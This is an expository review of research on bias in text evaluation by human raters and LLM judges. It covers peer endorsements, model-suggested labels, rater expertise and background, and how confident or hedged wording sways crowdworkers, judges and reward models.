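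The kind of text affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement between people and LLMs was 0.91 for sentence similarity but only 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for chatbot answers. The LLMs also agreed with each other much less about summaries (0.57) than the students did (0.93). A researcher who saw only the LLMs' pooled figure of 0.94 would conclude that they were reliable on summaries too.

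Changing the rating scale can shift scores while leaving the ranking of texts almost intact. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced a four-level humor scale with a seven-level one in their study of decision models, Jev's ratings fell by 7.6% of the scale's range. Across all the scales they tried, Jev's new scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with its original ones. The verbal descriptions of the levels also changed, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. Like a wording that raises every score, such a shift matters mainly when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, for example when a company releases only answers that score above it.

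### Claims about what other readers preferred

With each pair of texts, Agrawal and Mamidi also gave the models the supposed preferences of previous readers, 80% for one text and 20% for the other. They put these figures in a note separate from the texts and told the models to judge only the texts. They then swapped the two percentages and counted how often a model's choice changed.

When one text in a pair of jokes or other short texts was endorsed, Perplexity Decider changed its choice 40.4% of the time, Jev 22.0% and Clef Flash 10.1%. When a request was repeated unchanged, Jev and Clef Flash changed only about 3% of their choices and Perplexity Decider less than 0.1%. Perplexity Decider was therefore the most repeatable model but also the most easily swayed. All three models also moved towards the endorsed text on chatbot answers and summaries, where Perplexity Decider changed 27% and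 34% of its choices, respectively.

The judge's agreement with human preferences fell much less than these figures suggest. Compared with a note that gave no percentages, a note endorsing the first text in every humor pair lowered agreement by 4.6 points, and one endorsing the second lowered it by 6.0. The researchers had arranged the pairs so that people preferred the first text about as often as the second. An endorsement was therefore right about half the time, and the choices it corrected offset many of those it spoiled. The errors might not cancel in real use. If a site shows a judge the current vote count, for example, the leading text gets an advantage every time.

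Agrawal and Mamidi did not show the percentages to people, so their results can't establish whether the models inherit a human weakness or amplify one. Research on human raters suggests that other people's opinions can make ratings better or worse. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) reports that evidence from peers can help or mislead crowdworkers who judge whether a claim is credible, and that those who use it well are more accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues point to work in which earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings were noisy. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a short review, Gautam and Srinath (2024) warn that receiving information in stages can anchor annotators, though they present no new data.

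Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, provide stronger evidence that people follow a suggested verdict when they don't know where it came from. They gave annotators labels chosen by a language model and told only some of the annotators that the labels came from an AI.

### Human labels that start from a model's suggestion

Many teams now have a model label texts first and ask people to check the labels, hoping to save time. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as distrust of vaccines or a wish not to catch the virus. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions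 as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or as choices already highlighted.

When annotators could not see GPT-4's suggested labels, their majority vote matched 40% of them. When they could, it matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Seeing the suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

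The suggestions also changed what the annotations seemed to show about the community. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw the plain list of suggestions found 19, making it tied for second most common.

Some of the extra labels may have been right, since the task was subjective and GPT-4 may have pointed out things that a tired annotator missed. The same doubt applies to *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), in which people marked errors in translations. When a model had marked likely errors beforehand, the raters ended up with three times as many marked errors and gave lower scores. Either they had missed real errors when working alone, or they accepted false ones the model had marked.

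In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with known answers. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures and made some wrong. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the rules for what counts as an emission to catch.

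People who viewed AI favorably let more errors through than sceptics did. Participants who had to type in the correct value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their accuracy hardly suffered. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three right or three wrong suggestions. That last result counts against the idea that an AI's first few answers leave a lasting impression.

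Beck and colleagues' experiment shows that human review removes a model's obvious errors much better than its conceptual ones. The 31% doesn't measure how much the AI label misled people, because the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Difficulty explains at least part of the 31%, since only 21% of participants accepted the correct figure that came with one of the hardest tables.

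This matters when researchers later use the checked labels to test a judge. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy with the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions, although the model had not improved.

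Suppose a judge and unaided raters agree on 70 of 100 answers, and the judge is wrong on 20 of the other 30. If the raters instead see the judge's verdicts first and adopt half of the 30 they would have disagreed with, agreement rises to 85%. About ten of the judge's errors also enter the human labels, where they count as correct. A better judge that gets those ten answers right will be marked wrong on them.

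The usual checks on label quality don't reveal the problem. A majority vote can correct mistakes that annotators make independently, but annotators who have all read the same wrong suggestion may make the same mistake. Their agreement then overstates the quality of their labels, as Beck and colleagues point out. Checking the labels with a second model may not expose the errors either, since GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (0.62) than either matched those of the unaided annotators. Researchers can measure the inflation only if some people label a random part of the data without seeing any suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues' control group did.

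## Who the raters are: training, expertise and background

Two people can give the same text different scores, even when they answer the same question on the same scale. Some of these differences cancel out in a large group, but many evaluations use only a few raters, so the result can depend on whom the researchers happened to hire. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 39% of papers used between one and five raters.

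Whether a disagreement between two groups of raters involves bias depends on the criterion. If they disagree about whether a translation keeps the original meaning, at least one group is wrong, but both may be right about which story they enjoy more.

### Training crowdworkers to recognize machine text

Researchers have often measured a text's quality by asking raters how human it seems. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether crowdworkers could tell human and machine text apart. Each of 780 crowdworkers read five stories, five local news articles or five recipes. People had written some of the passages, and either GPT-2 or GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, had written the others. Crowdworkers identified the source correctly 58% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it came from GPT-3.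 With GPT-3, they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, although people had written only half the passages.

Clark and colleagues categorized the reasons raters gave in 150 comments. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 wrote grammatical text in many styles. Raters also disagreed about whether spelling and grammar mistakes were signs of a person or a machine. GPT-3 wrote one story about a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, and a rater thought a machine would not understand such a character.

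Another 1,170 crowdworkers did the GPT-3 task after one of three short trainings. The first gave written instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. The second gave three practice passages, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. The third did the same but showed each practice passage next to a passage with the same opening from the other source.

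| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | All correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| Practice passages | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| Practice in pairs | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice passages clearly raised overall accuracy, and the gain was not clear within any single type of text. They also shifted raters' attention toward content, which doubled to 50% of the reasons raters gave. Confidence rose by about 14 points but accuracy by only five, so using confidence to judge the quality of the ratings would have overestimated the benefit.

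### Practice with newer models

These results are dated in one respect, because models now write far better than GPT-3 did and many readers have had years of practice with them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, gave nine freelancers 60 articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o on the same topics. The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell them apart. The five who often wrote with language models labelled 93% of the AI articles as AI and only 3% to 4% of the human ones, though they had received no training or feedback.

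The inexperienced freelancers made some of the same mistakes as the 2021 crowdworkers. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than models. The experienced freelancers knew which words models overuse and that people make more grammatical errors than models do.

The majority vote of the five experienced raters was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which a model had rewritten to avoid detection. But one rater, despite their experience, caught just 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those that o1-pro had disguised. Five people are also too few to show how common this skill is, especially since Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first high scorer.

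Most people still seem to be bad at recognizing AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. This count makes people look worse than they are, because Ramos treated the number of raters as the sample size and many of the studies had very few. In one study, two raters identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with a sample size of two, the result did not count as clearly above chance. The larger studies are more convincing, and in two of them, with 565 and 600 participants, people did no better than guessing.

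AI models have improved much faster. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 models the same documents and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) 94%. A current LLM judge can therefore detect a text's origin where most crowdworkers can't, so origin could bias the judge but is unlikely to bias those crowdworkers.

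### Where crowds and experts rank texts differently

Failing to recognize an author would matter less if crowdworkers could still tell good text from bad. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowdworkers and three English teachers score short stories from 1 to 5. Reddit users had written 200 of the stories, and GPT-2 had generated another 200 from the same prompts. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, so the researchers expected them to score lower. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored.

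| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who saw one kind of story | −0.08 to +0.06 | +0.10 to +0.29 | +0.02 to +0.27 | −0.05 to +0.31 |
| Crowdworkers who saw both side by side | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.79 | +0.49 |
| Teachers, who saw one kind at a time | −0.06 | +0.65 | +1.28 | +0.73 |

The first row shows ranges because Karpinska and colleagues collected crowd ratings of the human stories on three days, from different workers each day. The human stories scored 0.31 points higher than GPT-2's for likability with one day's ratings, but slightly lower with another's. The reversals are small, and the larger problem is that the crowdworkers barely noticed a difference that the teachers saw clearly.

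Some crowdworkers can't have read the stories carefully. About 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. But much of the problem was that the crowdworkers had nothing to compare a story with. Those who saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side found about two-thirds of the difference that the teachers found. The teachers also needed comparisons, and said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. They cost little more than the crowdworkers, at $187.50 for 200 stories against $144.

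Translation allows a stricter test, because a mistranslation is an error whatever the reader's taste. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected new ratings of translations from a 2020 competition. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked every error and its severity. For Chinese to English, they compared two human translations with the output of eight systems. These five of the ten show the largest changes at the top:

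| Translation | Crowdworkers' rank | Professionals' rank, same scale | Professionals' rank, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |

A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' ratings would have picked THUNLP, which the professionals ranked below both human translations and four other systems. But the crowdworkers didn't strongly prefer it. Their scores for the top seven translations were within 0.08 points of each other, while the professionals' scores for the same seven spanned 0.37 points. As with the stories, the crowdworkers mostly failed to distinguish better texts from worse ones.

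The crowdworkers' ratings also showed a sign of bias. One of the English-to-German translations was a human translation that linguists had reworded to stay further from the original phrasing. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, and crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favor literal translations because those are easier to check. If so, hiring more crowdworkers would not remove the bias. Expertise alone may not be enough either, since the competition's own raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, and they ranked the reworded translation last of ten.

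Most automatic metrics in the competition matched the professionals' error-based rankings better than the competition's human ratings did. So even before LLM judges, automatic metrics could be more accurate than human ratings when researchers chose the wrong raters or the wrong procedure.

Disagreements between expert and general readers are harder to settle in fiction, which has no equivalent of a mistranslation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked readers to choose between two excerpts that imitated the same well-known author, one by a writer with a graduate degree in creative writing and the other by ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The readers did not know which was which. On writing quality, 28 readers with the same kind of degree chose the AI excerpt about a quarter of the time, judging by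 the reported odds. The 516 general readers, all college-educated, chose it 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The trained readers agreed with each other moderately (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the general readers hardly at all (0.08). This doesn't prove the trained readers right, because they may share a taste that their degree programs taught them. They had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own.

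When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts for quality, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The trained readers seem to have disliked the models' usual style, which the extra training removed, and were not simply loyal to human writing. The general readers' preference for that style could help a publisher judge what will sell, but a writing teacher might call it a failure to notice clichés.

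### Country, politics and personal values

When raters from different backgrounds disagree, it is again unclear whether one group is mistaken or wants something else. Karpinska and colleagues repeated their crowd experiment on human stories with workers from countries where English is not the main language. These workers rated coherence 3.45 on average, while workers in English-speaking countries gave averages of 3.92 to 4.11. The gap of roughly half a point or more is close to the gap between the teachers' ratings of human and GPT-2 stories.

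The workers' lower scores look like errors rather than a different standard for stories, because the teachers gave the same stories 4.38 for coherence. The workers also agreed with each other no more than they would by chance, which suggests that many were guessing or struggling with the language. Guessing pulls an average towards the middle of the scale.

Politics is less well studied in this setting. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people whether news texts came from a person or a machine and found only a weak correlation between political extremity and accuracy (−0.10), which could be due to chance. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). But machines had written about 98% of the texts, so a person who called every text machine-written would have scored well without any skill. The paper also reports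 2,318 judgments, although 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would have made over 5,000. The study is therefore weak evidence that politics makes no difference.

Disagreement between raters is most clearly legitimate when it is about values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them rate responses from 21 language models. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about the importance of value alignment, which had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Training raters can't correct that spread, because there is no right answer for them to learn.

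Measuring how much background changes the ratings is harder, because participants in PRISM chose their own topics. If older people rated the models lower, for example, they may have done so because they asked about different things. A fair comparison requires people from different groups to rate the same texts.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the participants from 52 countries for *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study that gives a rough idea of how much individual differences matter. They had used the earlier ratings to train two versions of a small language model, one that learned from everyone's ratings together and one that also learned a short code for each person's preferences. Participants talked to both versions and the original model without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

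The version trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the original model, and the personalized version scored 5.8 points higher. Adapting to the individual therefore added about 1.5 points, including the effects of personal quirks and any effects of age, gender or country. Most of what the model learned was common to the whole group, although part of the shared preference was for longer answers. The 1.5 points may be an underestimate, because a short code learned from a few conversations can't capture everything about a person.

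### Whose ratings LLM judges match

When experts and crowdworkers disagree, an AI judge can't match both. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human ratings from 20 existing datasets (JUDGE-BENCH). When people scored texts on a graded scale, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculation.

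The comparison combines different datasets, so another possible explanation is that the texts experts rated were harder to judge. Narayanan's study of summaries avoids this problem because experts and crowdworkers rated the same texts, and the judge agreed far more with the experts than with the crowdworkers. But Narayanan tested one judge on one dataset, so that result may not generalize either. Given both studies, researchers can't assume that a judge will agree more with either group.

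JUDGE-BENCH found that how well models match human raters depends heavily on the task. On the Chinese-to-English translations that Freitag and colleagues had released, GPT-4o's scores correlated 0.54 with the human ratings, close to the 0.62 correlation between a single human rater and the combined ratings. On one set of safety ratings, GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict (−0.24). People did not agree well on those items either, with a figure of 0.27 for one rater against the group. All the models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what judges mostly have to rate.

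These models date from 2024, but newer ones still fall short on some expert tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

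### Asking a model to rate as someone else

Some researchers try to recover different points of view by describing a person in the prompt and asking the model to answer as that person would. Kirk and colleagues tested this in *PRISM-X* by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. GPT-4o then read and ranked the four conversations the participant had held with different models.

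GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistent participants were by comparing each person's explicit ranking with the ranking implied by their scores. The two had the same favorite 69% of the time. GPT-4o's result was therefore about a third of the way from random guessing to participants' own consistency.

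Even that result may overstate how well the method works. The personalized model was the most popular of the four, with 32% of participants' first choices, so always guessing it would have been right about 32% of the time without any information about the participants. When GPT-4o had to hold the conversations itself, in the participant's role, before ranking the models, it did no better than this, picking the real participant's favorite 32% of the time.

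The simulation worked much better for the group as a whole. Each model's overall strength in GPT-4o's rankings correlated 0.98 to 0.99 with its strength in the human rankings. This is limited evidence, because the correlation covers only four models and GPT-4o reversed the top two when it ranked the participants' own conversations. Still, a simulated panel can distinguish clearly better systems from worse ones even when it is wrong about most of the individuals it imitates.

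Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found excessive agreement in GPT-6 Luna's simulated employees, which suggests that describing a person doesn't remove even a recent model's own tendencies. Still, GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might imitate people better.

### One verdict in place of many

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a question about grief, and 60 prefer the gentle reply and 40 prefer the blunt one. An AI judge that has to choose one reply can agree with at most 60 of them. If it chooses the gentle reply every time, the developer sees a result of 100 to 0 instead of 60 to 40, and running the judge again won't reveal that 40 people preferred the blunt reply.

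A reward model trained on all 100 votes can preserve the split. By the earlier formula, it would score the gentle reply about 0.4 points higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers it. But if a developer trains a chatbot to get the highest possible score, the training pushes the chatbot towards the gentle reply for everyone. The score also doesn't show which people wanted the blunt reply.

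Using many simulated people restores only part of the variety. Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated participants were far more alike than the real ones. Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the criterion. A single verdict would be an improvement if the 40 people had overlooked a mistranslation, but if they wanted a different kind of comfort, the judge has replaced their view with someone else's.

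Sometimes a rater considers more than one answer defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows that this can distort the usual test of a judge. For example, a rater may think a sarcastic comment could reasonably be called either toxic or harmless, but has to pick one label and picks "toxic". If a judge that would also accept both labels picks "harmless", the test counts a disagreement, although the two see the comment in the same way. The test can also count an agreement when a rater accepts only "toxic" and the judge picks "toxic" but would have accepted either label.

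Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable and comparing the resulting sets. In their tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges selected by ordinary agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the sets. Most existing datasets record only one choice per rater, so the approach requires asking people a different question. Researchers must also still decide whom to ask, and if all the raters come from one group, the sets will contain only the answers that group finds reasonable.

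## Confident tone mistaken for accuracy

Paid raters can notice a confident tone more easily than they can check for factual errors, which takes time and often knowledge they don't have. A rater who means to judge accuracy may therefore end up judging tone. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on crowdworkers by instructing language models to answer in a hesitant or an assertive style.

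### Hesitant and assertive answers

Five models, including Llama 2 13B, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The hesitant answers came from a hidden instruction to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. The assertive answers came from a hidden instruction to respond persuasively and with authority. Baseline answers had neither instruction.

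Crowdworkers read about 300 answers in each style and marked which of seven kinds of error each one contained, including factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevant material. Because an instruction about tone can change how many mistakes a model actually makes, Hosking and colleagues estimated the true error rate by carefully annotating about 60 answers in each style themselves.

| Style | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers found factually wrong |
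|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. In hesitant answers, crowdworkers reported more errors than in baseline answers, while the researchers found fewer. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught less than a tenth of the errors in assertive answers, about a fifth in baseline answers and just over half in hesitant ones.

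The researchers' percentages match 6 wrong answers out of 48 in the hesitant style, 12 out of 59 at baseline and 14 out of 57 in the assertive style. These samples are too small to show that the hesitant answers were more accurate. The crowd's figures come from more answers, and the difference between 7.1% and 2.2% is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 7.1% and 4.3% could be. Crowdworkers probably marked fewer errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones, although there is no sign that the assertive answers contained fewer.

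The hesitant instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table leaves refusals out, and Hosking and colleagues report that including them doesn't change the conclusions much. But removing refusals doesn't make the remaining answers comparable. The hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and some avoided the question. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained ordinary gin instead.

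Such evasions could also have led crowdworkers to report more factual errors. Crowdworkers marked 14.6% of hesitant answers as irrelevant or off topic, compared with 6.3% at baseline. Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues had slipped in answers to a different question, and crowdworkers marked these as factually wrong more often, even though an answer's relevance doesn't affect whether its facts are true. Crowdworkers may therefore have reported some of the extra errors in hesitant answers because the answers were poor, not because of their tone.

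### Why tone might replace checking

Elangovan and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology. People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process. They also let an overall impression influence their ratings of separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A smooth, assured answer makes a good impression, and a rater who doesn't check the facts has little else by which to judge its accuracy.

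The crowdworkers probably looked up few facts, although Hosking and colleagues instructed them to use Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, a median of over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", so participants had little but tone to judge by. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty. When it expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure", they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on the AI about as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is" as after an expression of certainty.

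Readers who can't check an answer can do better by trusting a confident tone. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But trusting tone misleads raters when the confidence comes from an instruction about style, as it did in the Hosking experiment.

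If raters rely on tone instead of checking facts, tone should affect their ratings less when they do check. To test this, researchers could record which raters look facts up, give raters more time, or follow Elangovan and colleagues' suggestion of splitting an answer into single facts and asking about each one. The explanation would be wrong if raters who had looked up every fact still reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones with the same content. Alternatively, a hesitant tone may make raters suspicious, so they check more carefully and find more real errors. To test that, researchers would have to compare the individual errors that crowdworkers marked with the real ones, since the overall percentages don't show whether they match.

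### Hedged answers and LLM judges

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, changed the tone of 2,000 answers to factual questions without changing their content. They had GPT-4o add a hedge or an expression of certainty to each answer, then corrected the results by hand. Five LLM judges decided whether each answer was correct. They were given a reference answer, so they didn't need to know the facts. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

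| Judge | Plain | With an expression of certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

When correct answers contained a hedge, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 points and Llama 3 8B's by 47, so giving a judge the reference answer doesn't reliably remove the bias. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, was barely affected. The drop also depended on the answers being judged. For correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points.

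About a fifth of the hedges, such as "I don't know", "seems unlikely" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", changed more than the tone. A strict judge could reasonably decide that an answer beginning with one of these doesn't commit to anything. A fairer test would use only mild hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

Judges without a reference also penalized hedging. In a second test, they chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. Adding a hedge to the correct response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. In a third test, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of a weaker model in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. A developer who used that judge would have ranked the weaker model higher because of the hedges.

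These judges are now old, and newer ones seem more resistant. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested the effect of assertiveness by having a model rewrite pairs of responses to make the better one less assertive and the worse one more so. Among the pairs each judge had originally judged correctly, the rewriting led GPT-3.5 Turbo to err on 35.3%, DeepSeek-R1 on 11.6%, o4-mini on 10.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 5.9%. Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge, did worst, at 68.4%.

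The low figures probably overstate the bias, because they include every correct verdict that became wrong but exclude wrong verdicts that became right. Across all twelve cues in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so many of its changes may be noise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

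Newer studies differ on how much a better prompt helps. Lee and colleagues warned the judge that expressions of certainty or uncertainty might be deceptive and, separately, had it reason step by step. Both helped, but neither solved the problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compared three ways of prompting a judge after making one of two responses sound more confident. Verdicts shifted toward the confident response by 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary method, 8 to 14 with the most vulnerable, and 2 or less with the most robust. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), LLMs gave confident job interview answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61. Attempts to remove the bias worked for some models, but others kept it or became more biased.

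Giving a judge tools may not stop it from responding to a confident tone, although running programs or searching for information lets it check claims itself and so might help more than a reference. The closest evidence concerns a different cue, a false verdict attributed to an expert. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge scored a program 0.99 for correctly copying all 200 rows of a database. With the false verdict, it scored the work only 0.70 and failed the program, even though it had confirmed with its tools that the copy was correct.

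### Whether the judges' bias matches the human one

Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of their question-and-answer items to nine people, three for each tone, with the same reference answers that the judges had. The people judged 87.3% of items correctly when the answer was plain, 87.3% when it expressed certainty and 87.0% when it contained a hedge.

These figures combine correct and incorrect answers, which can hide a bias. A rater who distrusts hedging will reject more correct answers, which lowers accuracy, but also more incorrect ones, which partly offsets the loss. On the same combined measure, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points, averaged over the answers from GPT-4 and Bing. With so few people and items, a shift of a few points in human accuracy could have gone unnoticed, but a 10-point shift probably would not have. So when a reference is available, GPT-4o and the smallest Llama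 model add a bias that people hardly have.

The evidence is less clear when people have no reference. In the Hosking experiment, the gap between the error rates reported by the researchers and the crowd was 17 points wider for the assertive style than for the hesitant one. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 19-point drop, because only 5 of the 17 points came from a change in the crowd's reports. The other 12 came from the researchers finding more errors. In Zhou and colleagues' game, an opening hedge reduced people's reliance on the AI by about 80 points, but the participants couldn't see the answer and weren't rating it.

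The evidence therefore suggests that hedging shifts the ratings of people and AI judges in the same direction, but not that the effects are the same size, and the match in direction doesn't extend to expressions of certainty. Most of Lee and colleagues' AI judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers when the answers included such expressions. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues' participants trusted them as much as plain statements, and Hosking's crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers. The difference may arise partly because many of the phrases added to the answers the AI judges saw, such as "Confidence level: high", are an odd way to sound confident. To compare the sizes of the effects, researchers would have to give people and AI judges the same answers, without a reference answer, and change only the hedge.

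### Training on ratings that favor confidence

A bias in human ratings matters more when developers use those ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model trained on human ratings. Suppose the reward model scores an unhedged answer one point higher than a hedged one, whether or not the answer is right. The chatbot then scores highest by never hedging, even on questions it gets wrong half the time, and its users can no longer tell which answers to check.

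The human preferences behind reward models seem to lean slightly against hedging. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, so raters rejected about 53% of the hedged texts, where 50% would show no preference. The hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways, so this doesn't show that the hedges themselves caused the rejections.

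Reward models show a much stronger preference for confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, reported that they favored responses with a higher stated confidence even when the responses were bad and otherwise identical. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on the same answers introduced by either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can recognize correct answers should prefer a wrong answer with the hedge to the same answer without it, but all five preferred the version without it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

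Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct answers, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction p that represents hedging. They replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. After this change, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong, which is close to what a developer would want. The correction did not noticeably lower their accuracy on a standard test.

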